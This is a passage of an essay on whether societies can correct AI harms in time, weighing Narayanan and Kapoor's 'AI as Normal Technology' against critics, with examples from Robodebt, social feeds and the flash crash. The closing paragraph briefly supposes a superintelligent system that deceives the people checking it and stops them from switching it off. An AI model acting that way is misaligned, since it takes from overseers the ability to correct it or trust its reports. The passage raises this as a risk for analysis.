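Their main example is medicine, where AI may discover drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how regulators could speed up testing without making it dangerous, and don't see the delay as a reason to relax. By similar reasoning, banning social media for children could allow time to improve the feeds, but would be a poor substitute for improving them.

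*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital may spend years testing a diagnostic program. If so, institutions have time to learn from early failures. But organizations aren't always cautious when the stakes are high. Australia introduced Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, without careful testing.

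The slow pace of organizations may delay the harm, but it also delays the repairs. A new feed can reach a billion people in a day, while a regulator may need three years to reach a decision on it. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this difficulty, since they say that institutions need serious reform. Their position is therefore a reason to prepare, but it does not guarantee that correction will come in time.

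*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using indicators to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to the risks of advanced AI. Indicators like these could show a government where it is weak before a crisis, but they would need testing against real shocks before anyone could rely on them.

Critics of the 2025 essay think there will be much less time. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that it underestimates how much superintelligent AI could change. Even without superintelligence, a system that reaches more people does more harm during the same delay. Suppose a faulty chatbot update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and different people every time. With 800 million users, that is 8,000 people a week. If the company withdraws the update within a week, the harm stops there.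 If correction takes as long as it did for Robodebt, about 2 million people suffer. (The rate of harm is invented.)

Fast-moving damage is less of a problem when the safeguards are equally fast. The flash crash unfolded in minutes, but the exchange's software paused trading within seconds of the worst fall. That worked because computers can monitor prices. A company could also withdraw an update automatically if reports of harm rose above a set level. However, no comparable measure exists for trust in elections or a teenager's self-respect.

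In the slow cases in the table, companies and officials caused the delays, and a court, a legislature or a determined journalist could pressure them. The software itself did not resist correction. Experience with feeds and benefit software therefore offers little reassurance about a superintelligent system that could deceive the people checking it or stop them from switching it off.
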